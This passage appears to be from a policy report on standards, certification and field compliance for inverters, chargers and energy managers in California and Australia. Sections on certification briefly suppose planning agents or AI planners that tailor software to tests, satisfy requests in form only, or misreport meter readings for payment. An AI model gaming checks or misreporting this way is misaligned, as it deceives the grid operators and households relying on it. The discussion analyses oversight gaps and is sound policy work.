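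Two months later, the utilities asked the commission to relieve them of this duty. They argued that the work needed more people and resources than they had, and that one state's rules should be based on standards from international bodies, in which utilities participate like everyone else. They nominated SunSpec to take over.

All the parties that replied agreed that the utilities should give up control of CSIP, but they disagreed about who should take over. Most preferred IEEE, an accredited standards body that has formal rules for balanced membership, review and voting, and that already publishes the standard on which CSIP is based. They included an Australian standards committee, which had good reason to want the change because Australia's rules depended on a document that three Californian utilities controlled. Several companies added that the organisation that writes a profile should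 be separate from those that sell certification against it.

SunSpec pointed to its experience, its free texts and its own consensus rules. It also argued that accreditation was unnecessary because CSIP is only a profile, and a profile may not violate the standard it is based on. But a profile can still change how devices behave. For example, an inverter that follows CSIP's advice on controls of equal priority can end up with a different limit than it would under IEEE 2030.5's own rule. Choices like this deserve the same scrutiny as the standard itself.

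Kitu Systems, another of the companies that replied, proposed that SunSpec make the urgent, uncontroversial fixes in 6 to 12 months and IEEE then deal with the harder ones over one or two years. It warned that IEEE was slow, might cost more to join and would charge for the finished text. The CPUC divided the work differently in December 2024, by subject:

| Task | Who has it | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
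| Updating the profile | IEEE | The CPUC's request |
| Updating the tests | SunSpec | The CPUC's request |
| Ensuring that devices work with the utilities' systems | The three utilities | The CPUC's order |
| Publishing instructions on what to certify | The three utilities | The CPUC's order |
| Proposing changes to Rule 21, or a Californian version of the profile if needed | The three utilities | The CPUC's order |

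The commission can give orders to utilities but can only ask IEEE and SunSpec. It therefore would release the utilities from their duty only once another organisation had formally committed to the work and started it. If IEEE failed to start within a reasonable time, the duty would stay with the utilities until the commission decided what to do next. Responsibility for a norm thus falls to those who can be legally compelled, even when everyone agrees that they are the wrong people for the job.

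IEEE committed to the CSIP work by approving a project on 13 February 2025, according to IEEE SA's *Standard for Common Smart Inverter Profile of IEEE Std 2030.5* (2025). By June, PG&E, SCE and SDG&E were describing IEEE as the agency now responsible for CSIP. Under the resolution, the commission's staff are to determine whether the work has begun.

Kitu complained to the CPUC that nobody could say exactly which tests a product had to pass. In response, the CPUC ordered the utilities to produce an instruction sheet within six months and to revise it within 60 days of any substantial change. The sheet lists the accepted certificates and who may issue them, but according to its first page, it does not replace any requirement in the tariff. A manufacturer still has to read the tariff, the profile, the test procedures and each utility's handbook to know its legal duties.

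It is still unsettled who will write the tests. In December 2025 IEEE approved a second project, to write its own tests, which is described in IEEE SA's *Standard Conformance Test Procedures for IEEE Std 2030.5* (2025). On 24 July 2026 CALSSA asked the CPUC to adopt these tests in place of SunSpec's when the new profile replaces CSIP 2.1, according to the CPUC's *Petitions for Modifications*. In a commission staff notice, *Instructions*, Aliaga-Caro (2026) set 14 September as the deadline for responses and called the petition "an informal matter". If the petition succeeds, IEEE will write both the rule and the test for it. That would weaken the separation the commission wanted but not end it, because independent laboratories would still do the testing. The separation was always weaker than it appeared, because Gordon Lum, who chairs the IEEE group writing the profile, is also one of two member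 leaders of SunSpec's test group. Few people know this protocol well, so separate bodies have to rely on the same people.

The CPUC also expected IEEE and SunSpec to work at about the same speed. In July 2026, 17 months after IEEE approved the project, SunSpec's slides still showed the change to the new profile as in progress, so Kitu's fast fixes would have been welcome. But SunSpec's revised tests were also still in draft, and SunSpec might not have finished the profile any sooner.

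The utilities' sheet requires the protocol as defined in "the latest version" of CSIP. Read literally, this would let a vote at IEEE change a legal requirement in California without a decision by the CPUC. The CPUC guarded against that by ruling that Rule 21 prevails if it conflicts with any of the standards, and that changes to the rule need a separate filing. A regulator can instead name a fixed version, as the federal charger rule does with OCPP 2.0.1. A fixed version is predictable, but someone has to remember to update it, and until then a maker who wants to sell OCPP 2.1 stations to grant recipients has to keep supporting the older version. With either method, a public body still has to read each new edition and decide whether to accept it.

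### Mandating a protocol or mandating behaviour

The main reason for a rule to name a protocol is interoperability. E.ON's and Ellevio's designs are incompatible, yet both would satisfy a rule that only required Swedish charging stations to reduce their power on request. Manufacturers can meet a requirement that their products be "smart" with a private interface that works only with their own servers, which ties customers to them. Naming a protocol also gives buyers and inspectors something definite to check.

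EDNA instead recommends that governments agree on what each type of device must be able to do, and keep protocol mandates optional or conditional. Protocols change faster than laws, so a mandatory text can fall behind, as CSIP shows. A government may also pick the wrong kind of protocol. EDNA argues that protocols that can carry prices and let the device reply can generally handle instructions and commands too, but those designed only for instructions and commands often can't handle prices well. A country that mandates the second kind may need to add another protocol within a few years. EDNA is mainly concerned with household appliances, where no protocol yet dominates. Its advice is less persuasive for inverters and charging stations, whose makers have already invested heavily in IEEE 2030.5 and OCPP.

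Germany's experience complicates the case for neutrality. Section 14a does not name a protocol, but strict security requirements for the smart meter gateway have pushed manufacturers towards EEBUS, a protocol for energy equipment in the home. EDNA describes EEBUS as detailed and well suited to energy, but too complex to make interoperable easily. The industry settled on it with less public argument than the CPUC had over CSIP. The result also meets only part of the need, because section 14a deals with overloaded local networks and provides no complete way to send prices.

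EDNA's most consistent finding is that neither kind of mandate works without good certification, preferably centrally run. In Australia, products nominally shared a protocol, but inconsistent certification undermined their interoperability, which EDNA calls "false harmonisation".

Mandating a protocol and mandating behaviour are compatible if each covers a different thing. A protocol mandate is justified at the boundary between two parties with different owners, because they need a common language there. Requirements for the equipment itself are better stated as behaviour, such as "no more than 4.2 kW while the limit applies", because the manufacturer knows best how to meet them. California adopted the first half of this arrangement in 2019, when the CPUC kept CSIP compulsory at the boundary but, as a concession to an industry petition, let manufacturers use their own protocols behind it.

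The choice between mandating a protocol and mandating behaviour matters especially for energy agents that plan. A protocol mandate covers the messages, and an energy manager that starts the car charger at 16:10 in order to stop it at 16:15 sends correct ones. A behaviour mandate can apply to metered consumption instead. This works well for a fixed limit, since drawing 5 kW under a limit of 4.2 kW is a violation whatever the reason. Meter readings are much less useful for judging responses to prices, because a household that keeps drawing power at 60 cents per kilowatt-hour may simply be willing to pay.

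A product rule mostly governs what a manufacturer sells, and a laboratory tests the software installed on the device at the time. A later update could give an energy manager a planning method that no laboratory has tested. Connection terms and operating licences suit such software better because they continue to bind the customer or the company after the update. Britain's plan includes both product rules for the appliance and a licence for the business that controls it.

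## Laboratory evidence: conformance tests and security analyses

When a Californian utility requires a certified inverter, it relies on a formal finding, based on testing, that the product behaves as a specification requires. Two kinds of laboratory work help to show how much assurance certification provides. Conformance tests check whether a product follows the rules when nobody is trying to break them, while security analyses look for what someone could do by deliberately breaking them.

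### How a conformance test works

In a conformance test, a tool simulates the utility's server to test an inverter, or an inverter to test a server. It sends a scripted sequence of messages and checks the replies against the specification.

The SunSpec Alliance procedures for CSIP contain 72 tests, covering devices, aggregators and servers. The early ones deal with basics such as security and timekeeping, and later ones with individual controls, such as a limit on output. Another 22 work through combinations of programs, default settings and events. One of these tests the rule that a superseded event never resumes:

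1. The test server offers a program for the whole system and a higher-priority one for the inverter's connection point. Each has a default setting and one event, and the inverter collects both events in advance.
2. At minute 2 the inverter should apply the connection-point event.
3. At minute 3 the system event begins, and the inverter should ignore it.
4. At minute 4 the connection-point event ends, and the inverter should return to its default, although the system event runs until minute 5.

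The test can be this exact because IEEE 2030.5 allows only one correct behaviour. OpenADR has no such rule, so a laboratory would have no grounds to fail a client for resuming the earlier event or for dropping it.

Most of the scripts test normal operation. Only two of SunSpec's 72 tests are classed as error handling, and one of those applies only to aggregators.

Programmers also use test suites without seeking a certificate. LF Energy's *OpenLEADR* is an open-source implementation of OpenADR 3 that passes 166 of the OpenADR Alliance's 168 tests. It does not yet support webhooks, which let the server notify clients of changes. The Alliance certifies only products that pass every applicable test, so OpenLEADR could qualify only if the other two tests didn't apply. This result is still useful evidence that people outside the Alliance can build nearly all of version 3 from the published text.

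### Three certification programmes

The OpenADR Alliance, the Open Charge Alliance and SunSpec each run a certification programme, and they differ in who does the testing and how much a product may leave out. The OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 2.0 Certification Policy*, last revised in 2019, requires an approved test house to test the product and, once it has passed, to try it with existing OpenADR products. For version 3, the Alliance's *OpenADR 3 Certification Testing and Process* describes a lighter process, an online session with a certification manager costing $1,250 for three hours including preparation, though the Alliance's introduction to version 3 still refers to a final check at a test house.

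Open Charge Alliance's *Certification Procedure* (2026) sets out the rules for OCPP certification. For CSIP, SunSpec Alliance's *SunSpec IEEE 2030.5 / CSIP Certification* requires testing at a laboratory authorised by SunSpec. SunSpec's engineers then review the test documents and recorded messages for a fee of $5,000 for members and $10,000 for others, according to its *SunSpec Certification*.

| Programme | Who tests | What a certified product may leave out |
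|---|---|---|
| OpenADR 2.0b | An approved test house | Features marked optional |
| OpenADR 3 | A certification manager from the Alliance | For a client, everything outside one chosen profile; for a server, nothing |
| OCPP 1.6 and 2.0.1 | One of five laboratories, three of them Korean | For a station, everything outside the Core functions |
| CSIP | An authorised laboratory, with a review by SunSpec | The few functions marked MAY |

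The OCPP row matters most to a grid operator. Smart charging is optional, so a station can be certified without being able to limit its power on request, and a buyer has to check which functions the certificate lists. In February 2026 the certification programme did not yet cover OCPP 2.1.

The number of products that have passed is hard to determine. SunSpec Alliance's *Product Certification Registry* lists an aggregator from the British company Kraken Technologies under certificate number CS-000110, which suggests that SunSpec has issued at least 110 CSIP certificates if it numbers them consecutively.

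### How long a certificate lasts

An OpenADR 2.0 certificate is valid for a year and renews automatically unless the OpenADR Alliance contacts the manufacturer. The Alliance may pick one to five products at random each year and test a sample off the shelf. If a company leaves the Alliance, the Alliance removes its products from the public list and lets their certificates expire. A product whose maker keeps paying could therefore stay certified for many years without anyone testing it again.

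An OCPP certificate's validity depends on the software version, not the date. When a manufacturer releases new firmware, the new version is uncertified and may not carry the logo until it has passed. The Open Charge Alliance can withdraw a certificate if, for example, it describes the wrong product or the manufacturer obtained it by fraud. But a certificate remains valid even if the Alliance later finds a mistake in the tests. If the mistake is serious, the Alliance warns the affected manufacturers, but their products undergo the corrected test only if the manufacturers apply again.

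The SunSpec Alliance has a similar rule in its separate cybersecurity programme. Under its *SunSpec Cybersecurity Certification Recertification Policy* (2025), old certificates do not expire when the requirements change, and a manufacturer that wants to meet the new requirements needs to pass only the new or modified tests. It is unclear whether CSIP certificates follow the same rule.

The OCPP rule on updates is the strictest. A manufacturer that repairs a security flaw loses its certified status until it pays for another test, but it would keep that status if it left the flaw alone. Some manufacturers update their software several times a year. To reduce the cost of retesting, the Open Charge Alliance offers an automated test that takes a day at most. The laboratory runs the messages but doesn't plug in a cable or present a driver's card, because the hardware was already shown to work when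 the earlier version was tested.

OpenADR is more flexible. The Alliance reviews every change and decides whether it needs full testing, some testing or none. Manufacturers can sometimes test minor updates themselves, but only if they own the test tool, know the protocol well and take part consistently in the Alliance's working groups. These conditions are a sensible way to identify competent engineers, but they also favour companies that can spare staff for meetings.

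An OCPP certificate can cover products that the laboratory has not tested itself. Manufacturers can group similar stations into a family, and the laboratory tests one representative. The manufacturer tests the others, and the laboratory checks the reports. Manufacturers can also show their own test reports directly to buyers. The Open Charge Alliance warns buyers and legislators that in this case nobody independent has confirmed which product the manufacturer tested, whether anyone intervened manually during the tests, or even whether the station works.

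### What a pass cannot show

The OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR Certification Process* describes testing as a "snapshot of all required functions" and excludes any intelligence unrelated to the message exchange. The certificate therefore shows only that a product handles messages properly. A home energy manager could still pass if it correctly read a request to reduce load by 2 kW and then did nothing, or if it started the car charger at 16:10 in order to stop it at 16:15.

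The limit is more serious for aggregators. An aggregator is a client of the grid operator and a server for its customers. The Alliance tests these two connections separately, but does not test what happens between them. An aggregator's software could therefore pass both tests even if it accepted a request from PJM and sent nothing on to the houses.

The Open Charge Alliance defines the certified version more broadly for management systems, to include "any part of the software that influences the sequence, timing and content of messages". An AI planner that decides which cars to charge more slowly clearly does this. Read literally, the rule would require a charging company to get a new certificate whenever it retrained the planner.

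The test would still not assess the planner's decisions. Each management system must provide a screen where the tester can fill in and send OCPP messages. The laboratory can therefore establish that the system can send a correct limit of 10 A, but the tester chooses that limit. The script does not check whether the planner would have chosen 10 A, or zero to save money.

Reports have the same problem. A test tool can check that a meter reading arrives on time and in the right units, but not that a client will report honestly a year later, when a higher figure would earn its owner a larger payment.

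Both alliances also sell manufacturers the test tool that the laboratories use. This helps manufacturers find mistakes early, but it also lets them tailor a product to the tests. The OpenADR Alliance asks them not to develop software solely to pass. The risk is fairly small for a relay or a simple thermostat, which will probably behave in a house much as it did in the laboratory. Software that learns from a household's habits or plans around its tariff has no real habits or tariff to respond to in the laboratory, so a pass is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

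### How a server knows which agent it is dealing with

A utility also needs to know that the inverter on the other end of the connection is the one it certified. Digital certificates serve this purpose. They have nothing to do with certificates of conformity, apart from the name. A digital certificate works in four steps:

1. The device holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see.
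2. An organisation that both sides trust, called a certificate authority, signs a small file linking the public key to the device's identity. This file is the digital certificate.
3. When the device connects, it presents the certificate and uses its private key to sign data unique to that connection. The server can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could have made it.
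4. The server checks the authority's signature and, where the system supports it, whether the authority has since revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the private key.

Most secure websites use certificates in one direction only, so that the browser can identify the site. The usual method is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also encrypts the connection. If both sides present certificates, each can identify the other. OpenADR 2.0 and CSIP require this, whereas OCPP offers three levels of protection, called security profiles:

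| OCPP security profile | Encryption | How the station identifies the server | How the server identifies the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | It cannot | Password |
| 2 | TLS | Certificate | Password |
| 3 | TLS | Certificate | Certificate |

Passwords are weaker than certificates because the station has to send its password to the server, and anyone who obtains it can pose as the station. With a certificate, the private key never leaves the device. *Security of EV-Charging Protocols* (Van Aubel and Poll, 2022) therefore recommends certificates on both sides for nearly all the links between charging companies, stations and grid operators.

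They also explain that the risk extends beyond billing fraud to the grid itself. The European grid can cope with a sudden imbalance of about 3 gigawatts, and they expected the total load from car charging to exceed that within a decade. At 7 kW per car, 3 gigawatts is the load of about 430,000 cars. Someone who could switch that many at once could affect the grid as much as several large power stations.

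### Protections that operators leave off

The most common finding about OCPP is that its protections are optional. Version 1.6 left TLS to the implementer, and Van Aubel and Poll note that it gave no guidance on which TLS settings to use. Encryption still seems to be optional in version 2.0.1, since the Open Charge Alliance's Core functions for that version include security profile 1, which has no encryption. *Cybersecurity of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2026) seems to overstate when it says that version 2.0.1 made encryption compulsory.

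Certification has since become stricter. To obtain an OCPP 1.6 certificate, management systems have had to support at least profile 2 since March 2025, and stations since October 2025. Profile 3 remains optional for both versions. The new rule applies only to new certificates, and customers may still use a product that supports encryption with encryption switched off.

Many chargers may not offer TLS even when their protocol supports it. *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity* (2026) reports tests in Germany of the connection between cars and fast chargers, which uses ISO 15118 instead of OCPP. The results cover models that make up about 52% of German stations, and only 27.4% of those stations offered TLS. The researchers think the true share is even lower.

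They attribute this to cost and administration, because the hardware was capable. A website can get a certificate automatically and for free, but providers in the charging industry usually want an initial fee and then regular payments for each station. Stations tended to support TLS where the operator wanted "plug and charge", a payment method that requires it. Operators seem to adopt TLS when it brings in customers, which suggests that recommending it in a standard achieves little without a mandate or a commercial reason.

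### Weak checks on identity

Sayed and Sarieddine (2026) tested 16 OCPP management systems in live use and report in *Vulnerability Research Update* that all had the same six weaknesses. The most important was that the systems accepted a station's identity number, which is not secret, as sufficient proof of identity. The researchers' simulated station could take the place of a real one, and the management system then sent it the real station's instructions.

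This undermines the rules on power limits as well as payment. Suppose a charging company sends a station a limit of 10 A for the evening peak. An impostor acknowledges the limit, the real station never receives it, and the car continues to draw 20 A. The company's records would show full compliance.

The original study appeared in 2024. Most of the official response came in early 2026, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published 12 advisories, one per company, covering 47 vulnerabilities. CISA says that one company, EV2GO, did not respond to its request for coordination, and that nobody had reported an attack using these weaknesses. NIST lists a flaw in another company's system, ev.energy's, as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function" in the US government's vulnerability database.

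Sixteen systems may not represent the whole industry, but chance is unlikely to explain why all of them fail the same checks. Sayed and Sarieddine also found about 5,000 stations online that still had their default settings. Their first recommendation is to require certificates on both sides. OCPP's profile 3 already provides this, so to that extent the fault lies with the companies that deployed the systems.

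Some of the fault lies with the protocol. According to The Hacker News (2023), the security company SaiFlow found that OCPP 1.6 did not define what a management system should do when a second connection claims the identity of a station already connected. *EmuOCPP* (Boussaha, Fresno Gómez and colleagues, 2025) still lists duplicate identities among the behaviours that OCPP leaves undefined, even though its analysis includes version 2.0.1.

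Boussaha and colleagues built a simulated charging network and used it to find five new attacks. They confirmed the attacks on nine targets, including a physical station and, with the owner's permission, a large company's working network. The attacks affect all three OCPP security profiles. Apart from duplicate identities, the main cause is the procedure for moving a station from one profile to another, which OCPP only partly specifies. The Open Charge Alliance has acknowledged some of the findings and may address them in a future version. The researchers did not test OCPP 2.1, so it is unclear whether that version is less vulnerable.

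A vague rule about identity is worse than a vague rule about overlapping events, because a dishonest client can choose whichever interpretation suits it.

### Certificates that nobody could revoke

IEEE 2030.5, by contrast, has strong identity checks, but they may be too permanent. According to *Securing the Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2021), the standard gives each device a lifetime certificate that nobody can update or revoke. This was reasonable for the home networks the standard was designed for, where the owner could unplug a suspect device. It suits a regional fleet of inverters much less well, because a thief who copied one inverter's private key could use that identity indefinitely.

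CSIP partly remedies this by requiring each utility's server to keep its own list of authorised clients. A utility that learns of the theft can remove the inverter from its list, but this does not warn other utilities or aggregators that trust the same certificate.

It is unclear whether the 2023 edition of IEEE 2030.5 introduced revocation. *Cybersecurity Issues in Local Energy Markets* (2025) credits that edition with robust encryption and authentication, but warns that mistakes in a product's code could still let through false events or unauthorised commands.

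The same paper cites earlier work that found more than 700 vulnerabilities in one open-source OpenADR library written in Java. These flaws were in the library, not necessarily in the protocol, and the total does not show how many were serious. OpenADR 3 may have removed some of the causes by replacing its own security requirements with widely used standards, because programmers are less likely to make mistakes with methods that many others have already tested.

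These findings don't show that OpenADR or IEEE 2030.5 is safer than OCPP. Researchers have studied OCPP 1.6 far more than its successors, and a little-studied protocol will have few known faults.

### Certified agents with their own interests

Conformance tests check whether a willing agent follows the rules correctly, while security analyses examine what an unwilling one can do and have mostly considered outsiders and impostors. An energy manager that plans for its owner fits neither description, because it can have a valid digital certificate and a certificate of conformity, send only correct messages, and still look for the cheapest way to satisfy a request.

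Van Aubel and Poll come closest to this case when they discuss legitimate systems that have turned hostile. Encryption and identity checks do not protect against such systems, because a participant that the others accept can use every feature of the protocol. If a charging company can switch stations off remotely, so can anyone who has taken over the company's server.

Their main proposal is that the original sender should sign important messages, so that the signature survives when another party forwards them. A station could then verify that a limit came from the network operator, which it cannot do from an OCPP charging profile today. The sender also could not later deny sending the message. Signed meter readings would make it easier to hold an aggregator responsible for false figures, but a signature proves who sent a reading, not that the reading is accurate.

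Van Aubel and Poll therefore see a role for monitoring and logs outside the protocols. Monitoring a self-interested energy manager means comparing its reports with readings from an independent meter over many events. A laboratory cannot easily do this in advance, because software on a test bench cannot lower a real electricity bill by misreporting.

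## Field evidence: what happened when the rules were deployed

Once an inverter is on a roof, its behaviour depends on the installer's settings, the household's router and often the manufacturer's servers, which relay its instructions, as well as on the software tested in a laboratory. California and parts of Australia have required inverters to support versions of IEEE 2030.5, and Australia's market operator has measured how many complied when it needed them to.

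### California: a capability that utilities seldom use directly

California's requirement for certified IEEE 2030.5 communication took effect in June 2020, after several postponements. QualityLogic's *The Drama of CA Rule 21* attributes the early delays to software and a certification programme that proved much harder to build than expected. Five years after the rule took effect, the OpenADR Alliance wrote that, to its knowledge, US utilities still made only limited use of the protocol to control inverters directly. Most working arrangements went through gateways or aggregators.

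The Alliance gives several reasons. A utility that controlled inverters directly would have to manage connections, security and data for potentially millions of devices it doesn't own, often using old computer systems. Many manufacturers found the protocol too complex to put in every inverter and preferred to translate it outside the inverter. Utilities also worried about being blamed if a command disrupted a customer's equipment or cut their solar output. The certificate authorities, tests and utility control systems also took years to set up.

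These reasons are plausible, but the Alliance promotes a rival approach, in which utilities send OpenADR requests to aggregators and IEEE 2030.5 is used only for the link to the inverter. The Alliance also gives no figures for how many inverters utilities control. EDNA, which has no protocol to promote, supports part of the Alliance's account. When the rule took effect, the utilities lacked mature procedures for sending schedules and controls, and manufacturers had no reference software to copy. A state working group was still documenting problems with testing and certification in February 2024.

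This evidence shows that a mandate can put a capability into new equipment before the utility has the systems and staff to use it, but not that inverters broke the protocol's rules.

The utilities also doubted that a certified inverter would follow their instructions. In 2019 SDG&E planned its own tests of the whole chain, from its server through an aggregator to the inverter. CALSSA, the solar trade association, objected that SDG&E's procedure was one sentence long and that the utilities had not shown they could test the 548 inverter models already certified. QualityLogic, which sells test tools, pointed out that the CSIP test did not check whether a message changed an inverter's output, and that the IEEE 1547 test did, but with a simulated sender in place of the aggregator or energy manager that would send real instructions.

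### Flexible exports in Australia

Australia needed to control its inverters sooner because, on mild, sunny days, rooftop panels can meet so much of the demand that the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) struggles to keep the grid stable. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) describes how each state has tried to make it possible to turn solar power down in an emergency.

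In South Australia, a household with new solar panels can choose a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW on each phase of its supply (many houses have only one) or a flexible limit of up to 10 kW. The network company, SA Power Networks, lowers the flexible limit to 1.5 kW when local lines are full and to zero when the whole system is at risk. About 85–90% of eligible customers choose the flexible limit, accepting occasional control because they can sell more power the rest of the time.

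The limits are sent using CSIP-AUS, the Australian version of California's profile. According to *What is CSIP-AUS?*, an industry working group released it in September 2021. EDNA says a trial reported in 2023 showed that CSIP-AUS could manage exports across network regions. SA Power Networks' *Powering ahead* (2025) announced that new and upgrading solar customers throughout South Australia could get flexible exports.

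Other companies found the profile harder to use. Manufacturers complained that its extra requirements for registration and measurements forced them to redesign much of their software. Network companies then interpreted the profile differently from one another and ran separate certification schemes. Manufacturers told AEMO they had to build a separate integration for each network, and that overseas head offices were reluctant to pay for this. According to EDNA, repairing the resulting incompatibilities cost far more than designing the protocol had.

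Australia has since moved towards a single set of tests. Standards Australia published a national specification with test procedures in June 2025. *CSIP-AUS Testing & Certification Service Launch* (Jones, 2025) announced that the Australian National University would start a testing service on 1 October, the day SA Power Networks' own service stopped taking new applications. New South Wales planned to introduce its scheme in 2026 and could learn from the earlier states. Most submissions summarised in the NSW Government's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism and CER Installer Portal Consultation Report* (2025) favoured high compliance with more time to achieve it.

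Queensland's early tests missed some problems. Bletchly (2025), in *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections*, reports that the state's network group, Energy Queensland, at first relied on a small set of tests and on manufacturers' assessments of their own products. In 2023 and 2024 it set up a complete system in a laboratory. The network's server sent CSIP-AUS messages to a manufacturer's cloud server, which used a private protocol to reach a household gateway that controlled the inverter.

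When every link was working, the inverter kept to a 1.5 kW export limit while still supplying the house. When the internet failed, the system fell back to its minimum export limit because it had not stored the limits for later in the day. When the inverter could not reach the gateway, it cut exports to zero, although the contract entitled the customer to export at least 1.5 kW. Both responses protected the grid, but they restricted the household's exports because of faults it had not caused.

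Energy Queensland then ran three five-minute tests on real homes on the afternoon of 21 August 2024. It first lowered the sites' normal limits, then imposed a 1.5 kW limit through a program with higher priority, and finally cancelled the normal program to return the sites to their fixed limits. Smart meters showed that 43% of the flexible sites in contact with the server exported more than they should have. Among flexible sites that had never registered with the server, 76% did.

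Some of the 43% may have been slow rather than non-compliant, since even California's profile lets a device wait ten minutes between checks. Fixed limits need no messages, and results at sites with them varied widely. Only 2% of the sites allowed full export exceeded their limit, compared with 45% of those allowed partial export and 81% of those allowed none. Bletchly judged all the fixed-limit sites by their highest five-minute reading of the day, which is a harder test.

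### Settings that installers choose

Many rules for inverters work without messages. AS/NZS 4777.2:2020, for example, defines how an inverter must react to voltage changes and grid faults, and the installer activates these reactions by choosing the right code from a menu. A few months after the standard became compulsory in December 2021, installers were setting only 37% of new solar inverters correctly. AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023) estimates that this share rose to 75–80% within a year.

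Most of the improvement came from manufacturers changing the menus. Some removed the old codes, some moved them to the bottom and labelled them obsolete, and others set the correct code by default. Manufacturers that relied on training installers made less progress. When a busy person has to activate a rule, a good default seems to work better than a firmly worded requirement.

These estimates depend on data that 13 manufacturers provided voluntarily, which covers only internet-connected inverters, about 65% of new installations. AEMO checked them against network companies' measurements of how inverters responded to voltage. The two usually agreed, but one manufacturer reported nearly 100% compliance where a network company measured less than 5%. Its inverters had the right code, but the code did not switch on the voltage response. AEMO also found software updates that had fundamentally changed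 how inverters behaved after installation, which testing a product only once would miss. Even in person, an auditor who tested inverters at random could not confirm the settings of around half of them, One Step Off The Grid reported.

### When the operator needed solar power to stop

South Australia's first shut-off scheme began in September 2020. Each new solar customer appointed an agent, often the inverter's manufacturer, to turn the system down on request. SA Power Networks telephoned the agents, who used their own servers to reach the inverters. Nobody tested the connection at installation.

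In November 2022, severe weather cut most of the state off from the rest of the national grid, and it ran on its own for a week that included some very sunny periods (Riesz, *Operating a power system on 100 distributed resources*). SA Power Networks deliberately raised the voltage on its lines, a cruder measure that makes inverters reduce their output, and this provided at least two thirds of the reduction. Only about 30–40% of the agents' systems responded correctly, and some of those may have been reacting to the higher voltage. In a drill on 22 August 2024, 49% of the agents' systems responded. The best agents reached 80–90% and the worst only 10–30%.

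CSIP-AUS did better. In an emergency on 15 February 2024, SA Power Networks set its flexible customers' export limit to zero. Of 889 sites that had passed a connection test and were exporting enough for their response to be judged, 74% cut their exports to almost zero. Another 12% had lost contact with the server and kept to the 1.5 kW fallback limit, and 14% showed no clear response. The August drill, with 2,335 sites, gave nearly the same result.

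However, these percentages leave out sites that never passed the connection test. AEMO also traced all 11.1 MW of solar power from new systems in areas where customers could choose flexible exports:

| What happened on 15 February 2024 | MW |
|---|---|
| Site cut its exports to almost nothing | 4.1 |
| Site lost contact and used the fallback limit | 0.8 |
| Household used the power itself, as the scheme allows | 2.2 |
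| Site had not passed the connection test | 2.0 |
| Site had passed the test but did not respond | 0.8 |
| Site exceeded its fixed limit | 1.0 |
| Site kept to its fixed limit | 0.1 |

The scheme therefore removed 4.9 MW, or 44% of the total. Poor installation and ignored fixed limits accounted for almost four times as much of the lost reduction as sites that failed to answer the signal. The fallback limit is the best evidence here for writing a rule into the protocol, because it worked at sites that no message could reach.

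Small losses add up along such a chain. In an example that AEMO bases on several states' experience, 92.5% of solar systems register with the network, 85% of those have remote control, 80% of those pass the connection test, and 75% of those respond. Overall, only 47% of systems respond. AEMO estimates the reduction at about 59%, because it also counts the effect of fallback and fixed limits.

| Scheme | Installed correctly | Response when called on |
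|---|---|---|
| South Australia, agents | Not tested at installation | 30–40% in 2022; 49% in 2024 |
| South Australia, CSIP-AUS | More than 80% by May 2025 | 74–76% of correctly installed sites, plus 12% on the fallback limit |
| Western Australia, private platform | 75–82% in July 2025 | 70–75% of correctly installed sites |
| Victoria, mostly CSIP-AUS | 70–80% in June 2025 | No large test by June 2025 |

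Speed is also a problem. AEMO wants a response within 60 minutes, and eventually within 15. Among the South Australian agents, four manufacturers' servers took between one and three hours to reach 40–55% of their systems, and possibly more than six hours to reach another 10–15%. The manufacturers have little reason to pay for faster servers, because no rule requires it and nobody rewards them for it. One Victorian network company tried to draft a service agreement for manufacturers but found no legal way to impose it.

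Western Australia measures this uncertainty. The retailer Synergy tests its whole fleet twice a year and selected manufacturers every month. If a manufacturer's systems perform badly, Synergy leaves them out of the capacity it promises the operator until the fault is repaired. A grid can cope with agents that obey three times out of four if the operator knows this in advance.

Some larger solar plants in South Australia appear to have reduced their output to avoid losing money, without any command. When the wholesale price fell below minus 35 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, the output of plants under remote control dropped to about half of what the sunlight allowed. Below minus 100 dollars, it dropped to 20–30%. Most households don't face the wholesale price, so the same signal would not affect their behaviour.

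### Commands without a reply

Australia's energy ministers agreed in 2019 to make AS/NZS 4755 compulsory for several kinds of household appliance. Appliances cannot reply to commands under this older standard, so operators cannot confirm that an appliance has responded and therefore cannot pay its owner for the response. EDNA notes that practical programmes have since moved to two-way protocols.

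Queensland's solar shut-off scheme has the same weakness, which inspectors there have measured. Since February 2023, new inverters of about 10 kW or more have needed a device that disconnects them when it receives a signal through the power lines. By May 2025, about 71% of the sites had the device, but only 26% of those passed their first inspection. Most of the failures were due to wrong inverter settings. The pass rate rose to 59% after the network companies notified installers. Because the devices send no reply, the companies could discover these faults only by visiting the sites.

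AEMO expects properly installed devices that receive a one-way signal to respond faster and more reliably than inverters controlled over the internet, because no manufacturer's server can delay the signal. A reply channel helps operators find faults and pay for results, but it does not by itself ensure that equipment follows instructions.

New Zealand's FlexTalk project looked for a two-way protocol for water heaters, air conditioners and heat pumps. It tested direct connections to devices and connections through home energy managers, plug-in modules and manufacturers' servers. According to EDNA's summary, OpenADR 2.0b proved suitable, and direct connections were more robust than those through manufacturers' servers. This is consistent with the delays in South Australia. But a follow-up trial of the findings had only ten homes, too few to show what share of a large fleet would respond in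 an emergency.

### What makes people comply

Network companies' one strong sanction is refusing new connections, and SA Power Networks uses it against installers. Its "traffic light" system checks what share of an installer's sites pass the connection test, and installers must meet a gradually rising threshold to keep installing. In June 2024 the company extended the system to fixed export limits. Compliance with those limits rose from 40% in February 2024 to 86% that December and 97% by June 2025.

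No protocol changed in that time, and a fixed limit involves no messages, so better measurement and the threat to installers' business probably explain most of the rise. Installers are a better target for sanctions than households because they need permission for their next job, while a household already has its panels and may not know that they are set wrongly. Sanctions for software agents may similarly need to fall on a company that will come back for approval.

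Meter readings make such sanctions possible because they show what a site did, regardless of what its software reported. But few of the parties have a clear duty to check the readings. Network companies told AEMO that nobody had formally assigned responsibility for monitoring and enforcement. In a submission to the Australian government, AEMO argued that accreditation should extend to checks throughout a device's life.

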